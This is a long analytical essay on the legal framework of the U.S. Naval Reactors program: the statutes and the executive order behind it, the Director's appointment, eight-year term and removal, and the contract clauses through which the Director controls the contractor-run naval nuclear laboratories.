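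Naval Reactors' statutory basis is now spread over three titles of the U.S. Code. The first clause is in title 10, the division is in title 42, and the Director's place in the NNSA is in title 50. The cross-references between them are partly out of date. Section 2406(d) still defines the order as the one "in force pursuant to section 1634" of the 1984 Act, and a reader needs the editors' notes to the Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* to find where that section is now.

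This definition ties the second clause to the first. If Congress had repealed the first clause in 2025 without restating it, a lawyer could have argued that the second clause no longer referred to anything in force. Congress repealed and restated the sentence in the same Act, so the argument is weak today. It would matter if a future Congress repealed section 6102 but left section 2406 in place, whether by oversight or on purpose.

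Parts of the order are also out of date. Section 5 refers to section 309(a) of the 1977 Act, but section 309 has had no subsection (a) since 1999. Section 6 still has the Director reporting through an assistant secretary. Congress overrode that sentence without changing the order's text, so someone who read only the order would get the Director's position in the department wrong.

Agencies have been slow to update their citations after the latest move. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), a directive on the safety of nuclear facilities, was approved on 5 August 2026, more than seven months after the repeal. It still cites section 2511 in the paragraph that leaves facility safety to the Director for activities under his control. The directive replaced one from 2012, so the drafters may have carried over the old wording.

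The mistake is probably harmless, because the same paragraph relies on the 1982 order and section 2406, which are both in force. Courts also usually treat a reference to a repealed provision as a reference to its replacement if Congress has re-enacted the same words.

Section 3111(e) of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) covers orders, rules, contracts and other acts of the Secretary of Energy or the Administrator under the Atomic Energy Defense Act. Those in effect on 18 December 2025 continue as if the official had acted under the new part of title 10. This savings provision keeps older contracts in force but doesn't correct their citations, and it doesn't cover a directive that the department issued the following August.

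The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make technical corrections to the new provisions of title 10 that resulted from the 2025 move. The corrections start at section 6114, so they seem to leave the Naval Reactors clause in section 6102 unchanged. The House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*.

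### Could a President still revoke the order?

A President acting alone appears unable to revoke Executive Order 12344, because a statute keeps its provisions in force. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items after signing them into law, because the Constitution gives him no power to amend or repeal statutes by himself.

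His lawyers might reply that the clause allows changes "by law", and that a valid executive order is a kind of law. Courts do sometimes say that executive orders have the force of law. But on this reading the clause would have had no effect in 1984, since a President could already change the order by issuing another. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a sentence of a statute without effect.

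The 2025 Act weakens the reply further. Under its savings provision, the old acts of the Secretary and the Administrator continue until someone revokes them "in accordance with law", and the President is named first among those who may do so. Congress evidently knew how to give the President a power to revoke, yet in the same section it restated the Naval Reactors clause without mentioning him. The contrast isn't conclusive, because the drafters were copying a sentence from 1984 and may not have compared the two provisions.

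The President has a better argument from the Constitution. Reagan issued the order partly as Commander in Chief, and a successor could claim that Congress may not dictate who supervises work inside the Navy. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to maintain a navy and to make rules for its government. In 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. To win, the President would have to show that Congress had no power to legislate on the subject. That would be very hard to show for the laboratories, which belong to a civilian department that Congress created. He might do a little better with the Navy half, especially if he could connect the dispute to the command of ships in wartime.

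The case law on Congress approving executive orders mostly concerns cases where a President acted on doubtful authority and Congress endorsed the result afterwards. In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co. v. United States* (1937), a shipping company argued that Franklin Roosevelt had no power to move the work of the Shipping Board to the Department of Commerce by executive order. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified the transfer, in part by voting the department money for the work. The decision shows that Congress can adopt an executive order without writing out its contents. But nobody was trying to revoke the order, so the Court did not have to consider whether a President can revoke an order that Congress has adopted.

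No court appears to have ruled on the remain-in-force clause, and it isn't obvious how a case would arise. If a Secretary of the Navy gave reactor maintenance to another officer, contrary to section 7, the Director would be the natural person to object, but he is usually a serving admiral and would be very unlikely to sue his superiors. Anyone else would have to show a personal injury before a federal court would hear the claim, and a general interest in well-run reactors would not be enough. A contractor might be able to show such an injury if it lost work or received contradictory instructions.

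Congress would probably have to enforce the clause itself, by calling the Secretary to a hearing, holding up nominations or withholding money. It used similar methods to save Rickover's career in the 1950s, when no statute protected him. The clause makes such pressure easier to apply because a committee can accuse the Secretary of breaking the law, not just of poor judgment.

### How easily Congress could change the order

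The clause does not protect Naval Reactors from Congress, which can change the order with a sentence as short as the one that preserved it. The annual defense authorization act is a convenient place to do so. Leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated a joint text of the latest act and released it on 8 December 2025. The House passed it two days later by 312 votes to 112, the Senate passed it unchanged on 17 December by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it the next day (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

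Section 3111, which moved the Naval Reactors clause, takes up more than 120 pages of the official print. Few members can have read all of it in those ten days. This time the drafters copied the clause exactly, but a small change could have passed almost unnoticed. A President who wanted one would have needed only the cooperation of the people negotiating the text. Naval Reactors therefore still depends on sympathetic members and staff of the Armed Services Committees, as it did when Watkins went to see them in 1981.

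## The Director's appointment, eight-year term and removal

Until Congress changes the 1982 order, its sections 3 and 4, which total four sentences, govern how the Director is appointed and removed. Section 3 sets the eight-year term, which no statute states. The remain-in-force clause only refers to the order, and section 2406 in the U.S. Code, on the Director's place in the NNSA, gives no term of years. Someone who read only the statutes could conclude that the Director has no fixed term.

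### Two appointments and a promotion

The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy each appoint the Director for their own department, with the President's approval. The Navy Secretary's request goes through the Secretary of Defense, who can therefore delay it. Because the same person must head both halves of the program, the two Secretaries have to agree on one candidate. If they disagree, the President can decide by approving only one of their candidates. The NNSA's Administrator has no formal role in the choice, although he will be the new Director's immediate superior in the Department of Energy.

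The Senate votes on the Director's rank, not on his appointment as Director. Under section 4, a Navy officer who becomes Director "shall be nominated for the grade of Admiral", the four-star rank. Section 601 of title 10 in the U.S. Code (2024) covers such promotions, for which the President nominates the officer and the Senate must consent. The Pentagon's announcement for Houston, printed in Seapower (2023), put him forward for appointment "to the grade of admiral, with assignment as director". A civilian Director would not need a Senate vote under the order, which requires only that his pay be set when he is appointed, but every Director since 1982 has been an admiral.

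A Senate vote on rank alone can still delay a handover. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked hundreds of military promotions to protest the Pentagon's abortion-access policy. *Senate OKs 11 four-star nominees, ending ongoing nomination fight* (Shane, 2023) reported that the Senate confirmed the last 11 four-star nominees that December. Houston was evidently one of them. He took over on 10 January 2024, more than six months after his nomination and just under a month after his confirmation, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Takes Over Top Post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. The dispute was unrelated to reactors, but it kept his predecessor, Admiral Frank Caldwell, in the post almost five months beyond his eight years.

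The order does not provide for an acting Director or let an outgoing Director stay until his successor arrives. Caldwell could remain only if the two Secretaries extended his term, which they presumably did.

Section 4 also protects the post's rank by requiring a four-star nomination for any Navy officer who holds it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of at least 20 per cent in four-star positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026). The President normally chooses which positions carry four stars, unless Congress has specified the rank by law, but the requirement in section 4 makes it hard for him to downgrade this one. The rank helps the Director because it makes him the equal of the Chief of Naval Operations, to whom he reports.

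### Seven Directors in 44 years

Eight years is longer than senior officers usually serve in one post. According to the Congressional Research Service, a tour normally lasts two years in most posts that serve more than one branch of the armed forces, three years for the heads of the regional commands and four for the service chiefs. Houston's term runs to January 2032, three years into the next presidency.

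Designing a reactor takes even longer. Houston told the Senate in April that research and design for the Columbia-class submarine began in fiscal year 2010 and construction in fiscal year 2021. Admiral Kirkland Donald was Director when the design work began, and the second Director after him was in office when construction began.

| Director | Took office | Left office | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
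| Kinnaird McKee | 1 February 1982 | 22 October 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Bruce DeMars | 22 October 1988 | 27 September 1996 | 7 years 11 months |
| Frank Bowman | 27 September 1996 | 5 November 2004 | 8 years 1 month |
| Kirkland Donald | 5 November 2004 | 2 November 2012 | 8 years, less 3 days |
| John Richardson | 2 November 2012 | 14 August 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| Frank Caldwell | 14 August 2015 | 10 January 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
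| William Houston | 10 January 2024 | In office | Nearly 2 years 11 months by December 2026 |

Four of the six completed terms lasted eight years or came within a month of it. Each new Director took office on the day his predecessor left, so the program has never been without a head. The Navy has had more than a dozen Secretaries in the same period.

McKee left 15 months early. Richardson left more than five years early, when President Obama chose him as Chief of Naval Operations. A promotion can cut short even a long term that protects the Director from being forced out, and no rule on removal would fix that weakness. The program lost some continuity, but it gained a Chief of Naval Operations who had just done the Director's job and to whom the new Director reported.

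The dates can't show how much of this stability comes from the order. Rickover stayed for 33 years on much weaker legal terms. The Directors since then have all come from the submarine force and had spent their careers under the program's rules, so the two Secretaries may never have had much reason to dismiss one.

### What mutual concurrence requires

Under section 3, as printed in the U.S. Code, the two Secretaries may "with mutual concurrence, terminate or extend the term of the respective appointments". They don't need cause, and they don't have to give the Director notice or a hearing, or explain their decision to Congress. As the sentence is worded, they also don't need the President's approval, though they needed it to appoint the Director. The Secretary of Defense, who handles the Navy's request when a Director is appointed, has no role in removal.

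This arrangement is unusual. The head of a military service serves "at the pleasure of the President", so the President can remove him at any time. The Vice Chief of the National Guard Bureau, by contrast, is removable for cause. The Director can be removed without cause, but only if two people agree to it.

If either Secretary refuses to shorten the term, the Director stays in both posts, and the Secretary who refuses doesn't need to give a reason. The Navy Secretary can't end only the Navy appointment, because that would shorten the term without the Energy Secretary's agreement, and it would leave the two halves of the program under different heads, contrary to section 2.

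Requiring both Secretaries to agree before a Director's term can be ended early matters because their interests differ. If a Director refused to certify a new carrier's reactors and the ship missed its delivery date, the Navy Secretary would have to explain the delay to Congress and might well want a more accommodating Director. The Energy Secretary is not responsible for delivering the ship but would share the blame for a reactor accident. Likewise, an Energy Secretary who resented the cost of the laboratories would have to persuade the Navy, which depends on their work. Lehman could let Rickover's appointment lapse without consulting the Department of Energy, but a Navy Secretary who wanted to end a Director's term early today would need the Energy Secretary's agreement.

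When the Director's term expires, the requirement that both Secretaries agree works against him, because either can block an extension by doing nothing. But if both agree, the order sets no limit on how long they may extend a term, so it would allow another tenure as long as Rickover's.

### If the President wants the Director gone

A President who wants to remove the Director can tell both Secretaries to concur, and the order doesn't require cause for removal. Both Secretaries serve at his pleasure, so if one refuses, he can dismiss that Secretary and give the same instruction to the successor.

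In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned rather than do so, and the deputy attorney general also refused. The third official in line dismissed Cox within hours, but the public reaction badly damaged Nixon's presidency.

Replacing a Secretary of the Navy can be just as quick. In April 2026 John Phelan left the post with immediate effect, and his deputy, Hung Cao, became acting Secretary (CBS News, *John Phelan out as Navy secretary in latest high-profile Trump administration departure*). President Trump spoke of conflicts between Phelan and other officials, some over shipbuilding. Nothing connects the episode to Naval Reactors. Trump did not announce that he would nominate Cao for the permanent job until September (Ceder, 2026, *Trump to nominate Hung Cao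 as Navy secretary*). In the months between, one of the two concurrences would have had to come from an acting official. An acting Secretary generally has all the powers of the office, so Cao's agreement would probably have been enough.

Mutual concurrence therefore protects the Director well against removal by a single department, but it would do little to stop a determined President. The President would still have to involve two Cabinet departments, and either could warn the Armed Services Committees before the Director was removed.

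### Reassignment and retirement

Most Directors are serving officers, so there are other ways to remove them. In military law, dismissing an officer means expelling him from the service. This requires a court-martial sentence or, in wartime, an order from the President, after which the officer can demand a court-martial. As the Congressional Research Service explains, relieving an officer of his post or reassigning him is a much less serious step. It changes his duties and rests on the command authority that runs down from the President.

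If the President, or the Secretary of Defense on his behalf, ordered the Director to another post, the Director could argue that section 3 provides only one way to cut his term short and that Congress has given the section the force of statute. If his military superiors could simply reassign him, the requirement of mutual concurrence would have no effect for a Director who is a serving officer, as every Director since 1982 has been. The President would answer that Congress can't stop the Commander in Chief from moving an admiral. The Director seems to have the better reading of the text, but he would have trouble getting a court to enforce it. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court refused to review the Army's choice of duties for a drafted doctor, reasoning that judges should not run the Army.

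An admiral who received such an order would almost certainly obey it or retire. According to the version of section 601 in the U.S. Code (2011), an officer's four-star grade normally ends when he leaves the position that carries it, so an officer with no other four-star post to move to is under strong pressure to retire.

Congress would not necessarily hear from the President if he removed the Director. Since December 2025 he has had to notify Congress within five days, with a statement of his reasons, when he removes or transfers a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the head of a combatant command. Congress added this duty in the same Act that restated the remain-in-force clause, but did not extend it to the Director of Naval Reactors.

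Age can also cut a term short. Under the U.S. Code's *Age 64*, the rule for generals and admirals, an officer must retire at the start of the month after his 64th birthday. The Secretary of Defense can defer this to 66 for the most senior officers, and the President can defer it to 68. Neither needs the Energy Secretary's agreement to withhold a deferral. An officer who is 56 or older when he becomes Director will usually need a deferral to finish his term. Caldwell turned 64 in March 2023, five months before his eight years were up, so the Secretary of Defense or the President must have deferred his retirement. Houston was born in 1968 and can't reach the age limit before his term ends.

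Retirement from active duty would not necessarily end the directorship, however, because section 2 of the order allows a retired officer to be Director. As worded, the order would let a Director whose retirement was not deferred stay on as a retired admiral until the two Secretaries agreed to remove him. Nobody seems to have tried this since 1982.

### The courts and fixed terms

American courts have not treated a fixed term alone as much protection against removal. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), a federal prosecutor with a four-year appointment sued after President Cleveland removed him early. The Supreme Court held that Congress had meant the four years to limit how long he could serve, not to guarantee him the full term.

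The Director has a slightly stronger argument against early removal than Parsons did, because section 3 specifies who may end the term early. *United States v. Perkins* (1886) also helps him. In that case, the Secretary of the Navy had discharged an engineer whom the Navy no longer needed, although a statute barred peacetime dismissals without a court-martial. The Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint a lower-ranking officer, Congress may also restrict that officer's removal.

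More recent rulings have favoured the President. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down a law that let the President dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause. A lawyer for the President could cite this against any restriction on removing the Director of Naval Reactors, who also heads his office alone. But the bureau's director had no superior who could give her orders, whereas the Director of Naval Reactors works under two Secretaries who take orders from the President.

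*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns a similar restriction. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without alleging any of the grounds the statute requires, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. That December it heard argument on whether Congress may protect commissioners in this way and whether a court can order a dismissed official back into office.

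The Director's position is much the same under either answer to the first question. A ruling for Slaughter would preserve the protection of commission members, which the Director is not, while a ruling for Trump would remove a for-cause requirement that section 3 doesn't contain. Only a very broad ruling, that Congress may not restrict the President's power to dismiss any executive official, would threaten the requirement of mutual concurrence. Its main effect would be to let the President remove the Director himself instead of instructing the two Secretaries to do it. The second question could matter more in practice. If courts can't reinstate officials, a Director removed unlawfully might recover his lost pay but would not get his office back.

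### The removals of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has removed an exceptional number of senior officers since February 2025. Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) lists ten generals and admirals who were dismissed, were pushed out or left early. Trump dismissed General CQ Brown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about 16 months into a four-year term. Hegseth dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the Chief of Naval Operations, the same month. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, retired in April 2026 with more than a year left in his term, reportedly at Hegseth's request. Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, defended the practice by saying that civilian leaders "get to pick the leaders that they want", in testimony later broadcast in PBS's *Army secretary's resignation adds to turmoil at Pentagon under Hegseth*.

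Houston is not on the list and is still Director, although both Secretaries who appointed him left office with the Biden administration in January 2025. Franchetti, who attended his change of command, lost her post a month later.

Houston's survival is weak evidence that the Director has special protection. In September 2026 Hegseth said that dismissals and cuts to positions had together removed about one in five generals and admirals, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026). Even by that count, most senior officers are still in place without any special protection. There is also no public sign that Trump or Hegseth wanted Houston out.

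General Timothy Haugh's case is a better comparison. Like the Director, Haugh held two posts, as head of the National Security Agency and of the military's Cyber Command. He lost both in April 2025, and the administration gave no official explanation. But both of his posts were in the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Hegseth has authority over the Navy Secretary but not the Energy Secretary, so he could not use the procedure in section 3 against the Director without the Energy Secretary's help.

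### The FBI Director's ten years

The director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation has the best-known long term in the executive branch. J. Edgar Hoover ran the bureau and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972. In 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term, to prevent another tenure like Hoover's and to give directors some distance from the President who appointed them. The President needs the Senate's consent to appoint a director but not to dismiss one, and the law doesn't require cause for removal.

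Six FBI directors have taken office and left since the 1976 law. Only Robert Mueller completed ten years, and Congress passed a law in 2011 that let him stay for twelve. President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, after a Justice Department report criticised his use of government money and aircraft. Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term, while the bureau was investigating Russian interference in the election that Trump had won. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years left, after Trump announced that he wanted Kash Patel in the job. William Webster left after about nine years and Louis Freeh after about eight.

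The fixed term has a better record at Naval Reactors than at the FBI. Section 3 also makes it harder for a single official to remove the Director, and easier to keep a good one, since an extension needs the approval of two Secretaries rather than an Act of Congress. But the FBI investigates politicians, including Presidents and people close to them, while a President could serve two terms without caring about any decision the Director of Naval Reactors made. Comey's dismissal shows that a fixed term can fail to protect a director when the President does care, and no Director of Naval Reactors appears to have been in that position since 1982.

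## How the law reaches the contractor-run laboratories

The 1982 order and the statutes behind it bind officials and don't mention Fluor Marine Propulsion or any earlier operator of the laboratories. An engineer at Bettis or Knolls follows the Director's decisions because the engineer's employer signed a contract promising to follow them.

Some laws bind the engineer personally. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, anyone who passes secret reactor data to an unauthorised person can go to prison. But no statute makes it an offence to choose a valve the Director objects to, and adding the Naval Reactors statutes to a contract would not change that. The Department of Energy's contract for the Savannah River Site, another NNSA facility, lists sections 2406 and 2511 among the laws that apply there, but those sections impose no duties on the company.

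### From the Director to the engineer

Section 5 of the order requires the Secretary of Energy to assign the Director "direct supervision" of the laboratories. The Director needs a contracting officer to turn this into an obligation on a company. Contracting officers have written authority to sign, change and end contracts for the government, which comes from procurement law and the department's own delegations.

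The contracting officers for the laboratories work in the Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office, which has branches near Pittsburgh and in Schenectady. The field office is part of Naval Reactors, so the contracting officers are the Director's subordinates. The field office's manager signed the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), the contract with Bechtel Marine Propulsion, which ran the laboratories until 2018. It was a management and operating contract, the kind the government uses when a company runs a government-owned laboratory or plant.

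Bechtel agreed to follow whatever "directions and instructions, not inconsistent with this contract" the department thought necessary, and to use its own best judgment where the department gave none. In a separate clause, headed "General Direction and Control", it acknowledged that Naval Reactors provides "technical and administrative direction and approval for all work". These two clauses are the basis for technical direction, meaning instructions about engineering work that a contractor must follow under its contract.

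The present contract, the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* of July 2018 with Fluor, also has a "General Direction and Control" clause. As in Bechtel's contract, only designated contracting officers may accept work that doesn't meet the contract, waive a requirement or change a term. A headquarters engineer can reject a drawing but can't excuse the company from a test the contract requires.

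Bechtel's contract made the company responsible for hiring and training the laboratory staff, so a Bettis engineer takes formal orders from a company manager, who has to pass on Naval Reactors' decisions. In practice, Naval Reactors and the company are in constant contact. Bechtel had to give Naval Reactors access to its staff, internal critiques and audits, and had to report problems in technical programs, important personnel matters and questions from journalists.

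### The two contracts with Fluor

Fluor Marine Propulsion works under two contracts, one with the Department of Energy and one with the Navy. The Department of Energy estimated the cost of its contract at $8.5 billion for the five years from October 2018, with an option for five more years at the same amount. The Navy's contract could reach $13.07 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Fluor Wins Potential $13B US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Support Contract* (2018). Together the contracts would total about $30 billion over ten years if the government used every option.

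Fluor isn't guaranteed these sums. Three days before Fluor took over the laboratories, the contracting officer committed about $262 million to the Energy contract, and the rest depends on what Congress votes each year. The Navy has bought its share of the work in smaller pieces. It exercised an option of about $1 billion for fiscal year 2020, according to Exchange Monitor. In June 2025 it added $560 million, according to EnvZone's *$560M Boost* (2025). That money came from Navy accounts for maintenance, research and shipbuilding.

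The Department of Energy has used its five-year option on the laboratory contract, which now runs to 30 September 2028 (Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*). The contract's ceiling has risen from $17 billion to $18.5 billion, with $14.8 billion awarded so far, according to *Definitive Contract #89233018CNR000004* on the contract tracker Govly.

The option clause limits the contract to ten years, apart from the handover period, so the government will need a new contract or a specially justified extension after September 2028. Neither department appears to have opened a competition yet. There is still time, since the last competition took just over six months. The Department of Energy asked for proposals on 2 January 2018, received Fluor's on 5 March and signed the contract on 12 July. On the same schedule, the next request would go out in early 2028.

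Fluor Corporation set up Fluor Marine Propulsion for this work and has guaranteed its performance. Naval Reactors can take a complaint directly to a named executive at the parent company or to members of its corporate board. In 2018 that executive was Tom D'Agostino, who had once been the Director's superior in the Department of Energy as Administrator of the NNSA.

### The clauses that carry the power

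A DOE directive is an internal order, policy or standard of the Department of Energy, and it binds a contractor only once it is in the contract. Under the department's standard clause, 48 CFR 970.5204-2, the contractor must comply with every directive on an attached list. The contracting officer can add to the list without the contractor's consent but must give notice first. The contractor then has 30 days to report how the new directive would affect cost, schedule and technical performance, and whether it conflicts with other contract terms. The contracting officer then decides whether to add the directive.

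The Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, dated September 2018, updates Fluor's list of directives and pairs several of them, such as the one on emergency management, with an "implementation bulletin". The bulletins appear to be Naval Reactors' own instructions for applying each directive at its sites. If so, the Director has considerable influence over how general departmental rules apply at Bettis.

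Under the standard "Changes" clause, the contracting officer may order the company to add, drop or vary work within the general scope of the contract. If the order materially changes the amount or character of the work, the company normally has 30 days to ask for a higher fee. It can't wait for an agreement on the fee before starting the changed work.

Two inspection clauses let the government examine the work and the premises while the work is going on. If a service falls short, the government can make the company do it again for no additional fee. If the company doesn't, the government can have someone else do the work and reduce the fee, or terminate the contract for default.

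The government has unusually detailed control over who works at the laboratories. DOE contracts normally list key personnel whom the company may not replace without the contracting officer's written approval. In its DOE contract, Bechtel also agreed to recruit young professionals and fill all key management positions from inside the Naval Reactors program, appointing outsiders only in exceptional cases and with prior approval. The order gives the Director a right of concurrence only against other officials, and this agreement turns that right into a promise by the company. It also prevents a new operator from bringing in many of its own managers. The standard clause on the contractor's organisation goes further. It lets the contracting officer, with the Secretary of Energy's approval, require the company to take an employee off the work, even its most senior manager.

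Naval Reactors also controls the company's day-to-day spending. Bechtel had to stay within limits on staff numbers, travel, overtime and capital purchases, and needed approval for the pay of anyone earning more than $115,000. Fluor's contract caps spending on long-service awards at $250,000 a year and allows certain night-shift workers in Idaho a paid 25-minute meal break.

The company's fee is small. The government reimburses the allowable costs of the work and pays a fixed fee on top. Under the Energy contract, the contracting officer sets this fee each year by looking up the maximum for that volume of research work in a federal schedule and multiplying it by the percentage the company offered in its bid. Bechtel offered 82.5 per cent and was due about $7.8 million for fiscal year 2016, or 0.8 per cent of the estimated costs of $978 million. Fluor offered 50 per cent, which would have come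 to about $4.8 million for the same work. The Navy contract provides a separate fixed fee.

A fixed fee leaves the Director little to withhold. It also gives the company little reason to resist him, because the fee doesn't rise if the company finds a cheaper design or fall if the Director insists on an expensive one. Naval Reactors still used its assessments of Bechtel's performance to decide how much work and money the company would get and whether to extend its contract. Fluor's only extension under the Energy contract has already gone through, so the next competition is now the stronger incentive.

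Most of the intellectual property goes to the government. Under the standard data clause for DOE laboratories, the government owns the technical data and software that the contractor first produces in the work. Bechtel could use such information only for the contract, and for 20 years it needed permission to publish anything about the work. Inventions also normally belong to the government, unless it waives its rights. Since the 1980s Congress has let universities and small firms keep most inventions they make with federal money, but the department may make an exception for laboratories devoted mainly to naval propulsion or weapons. The government could therefore keep its rights to Bettis's inventions even if a university ran the laboratory.

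Finally, the government can end the contract whenever the contracting officer decides that doing so is in the government's interest, without having to show that the company did anything wrong. It can also terminate for default, usually after giving the company ten days to correct the failure. The company has no similar right to leave if it dislikes the Director's decisions.

### What government ownership adds

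Terminating Fluor's contract is a stronger threat because the government owns the four sites, the reactors and the nuclear fuel. If Fluor owned Bettis, it could lose the contract and still have the test equipment, the drawings and perhaps the only building suitable for the work, and the government would have to bargain for them. Under the security clause in Bechtel's contract, a departing contractor had to return all enriched uranium and could keep classified documents only with permission.

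The staff also stay when the company changes. In 2008 Naval Reactors combined the separate contracts for Bettis and Knolls and required Bechtel, the new operator, to offer every existing employee the same base pay and benefits. Employees remained in their pension plans and kept their accumulated service. Those who received a job offer from Bechtel got no severance pay, which gave them another reason to stay.

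These arrangements make it quick and cheap to replace the operator. The Department of Energy allowed about three months for Fluor to take over from Bechtel and estimated that the transition would cost $250,000.

The government still needs a company willing to take the job. Only two companies submitted offers for the Navy contract in 2018, and the fees are low for a business of this size. If only one company bid next time, Naval Reactors could still direct it, but a threat to replace it would be less convincing.

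### Who pays for an accident

A company that runs reactors for a fee of less than 1 per cent could not sensibly risk its whole business on an accident. The Price-Anderson Act removes most of that risk. It requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its nuclear contractors by paying the public's claims for a nuclear accident that arises from the contract work, up to $10 billion per accident, a limit the department adjusts for inflation. The protection extends to subcontractors and others who may be liable, and it covers even gross negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the department's authority to make these agreements to the end of 2065.

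The indemnity supports the Director's control because it relieves Fluor of most of the financial risk of his engineering decisions. If Fluor had to pay for a reactor accident, its lawyers and insurers would probably demand a veto over any design they considered dangerous. Because the government would pay, Fluor can accept a decision it would not have made itself. But it also has less financial reason to object when the Director is wrong.

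Contractors can also face claims that don't arise from nuclear accidents, and *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives them a defence when the claim concerns a design defect in military equipment. A Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and his father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that wants this protection should put its objections in writing and then build what the government approved.

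### When the Director rejects a design

Knolls is leading the design work for the Columbia-class submarine, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. Suppose its engineers want to use a new alloy in a valve because the alloy is easier to machine. Headquarters engineers think the new alloy has too short a record in reactor water, and the Director decides Knolls must keep the old alloy.

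If Fluor's obligations match Bechtel's, the company can't proceed with the new alloy, because Naval Reactors must approve the work. Its managers have to tell the design team to return to the old material and revise the drawings. If they knowingly spent money on the new valve without a required approval, the government would not have to reimburse Fluor.

The company can still argue against the decision. Its engineers can present test results, and the head of the laboratory can raise the matter in one of his regular private conversations with the Director. Neither the order nor the contract provides for an outside engineer to settle a technical disagreement. An employee who suspected fraud or mismanagement behind the decision could report it to the department's Inspector General, and Fluor's contract forbids the company's managers to retaliate.

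Fluor's legal grounds for a dispute are much narrower than its engineering ones. It could argue that the instruction conflicts with the contract, falls outside the contract's scope or changes the work enough to justify a larger fee. It would submit a claim to the contracting officer. If the officer rejected the claim, Fluor could appeal to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Under the Navy contract, board appeals would go to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals instead.

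A claim over the valve would probably fail, since choosing and rejecting materials is a normal part of design work and the government is already paying for the redesign. Even a successful claim would bring the company only money or a ruling on what the contract means, and the board could not order the Navy to install the new valve. Bechtel's contract also included the stricter version of the federal disputes clause, which requires a contractor to keep working as directed while any dispute related to the contract is pending.

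If Fluor refused outright, the contracting officer could decline to pay for work on the new valve, reduce the fee and seek the removal of the responsible manager. He could also give formal notice of default and terminate the contract if the company did not comply. Fluor would lose the remaining fees and its best chance of winning the next contract, and a termination for default would hurt its bids for other federal work. If it built the unapproved valve anyway, it would also weaken its defence under *Boyle*. After a termination, the engineers who preferred the new alloy would probably soon be working at the same laboratory for another contractor, on a valve made of the old alloy.

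Terminating the contract would also hurt Naval Reactors, because changing operators in the middle of the Columbia program would distract thousands of people. If the problem were a single valve, Naval Reactors would be much more likely to telephone Fluor's parent company.

### What other laboratories have too

Most of these powers are ordinary for DOE laboratories. Any company that runs one can expect the clauses on directives, changes, inspection, key personnel and termination, and it normally works in government-owned buildings. The indemnity is also standard. The Department of Energy's *Part II Contract Clauses* (2021), from an unrelated request for proposals, includes the same nuclear hazards agreement.

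Even technical direction is common. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, allows a department representative to redirect effort, shift the emphasis between tasks and require the contractor to pursue "certain lines of inquiry". But the standard version of this clause requires the representative to give the direction in writing and stay within the statement of work. If the contractor believes that an instruction would change the contract's cost or schedule, it must not proceed and must notify the contracting officer within five working days.

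| Link in the chain | Other DOE laboratories | Naval Nuclear Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the program | Usually an official whom the President or Secretary can replace at will | A Director with an eight-year term and duties that statute protects |
| Customers | Often several offices with different priorities | Two departments, with one Director in charge of the work for both |
| Technical direction | Within the limits of the standard clause | Approval of "all work" in Bechtel's contract |
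| Managers | Government approval of key personnel | The same, plus promotion from inside the program |
| Fee | Often depends partly on performance | Fixed each year |
| Choice of nuclear safety directives | A senior official outside the program may have to agree | Naval Reactors has an exemption |

The last row refers to the Department of Energy's *Central Technical Authority Responsibilities Regarding Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2007). For most new nuclear contracts, the order requires a designated senior official to agree to the list of directives before the department asks for bids. It excludes Naval Reactors on the basis of the 1982 order.

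Fluor's contracts with the Navy and the Department of Energy cover much of the same workforce, so it matters that one Director manages both. If separate officials managed them, the company could tell the Navy that the Department of Energy had approved a design, or use one department's deadline to resist the other's safety requirement. The Director can prevent this by giving the same answer under both contracts.

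Naval Reactors differs from the rest of the department most in who uses the contract clauses. It employs engineers who can read a contractor's calculations, find a mistake and specify an alternative. The contracts can't be the main reason for the looser oversight that Krahn described elsewhere in the department, since Fermilab's also provides for technical direction. Another office could easily copy the approval clause from Bechtel's contract, but without such engineers it would have to rely on the contractor to tell it which designs to approve.

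## How the law reaches ships, shipyards and crews

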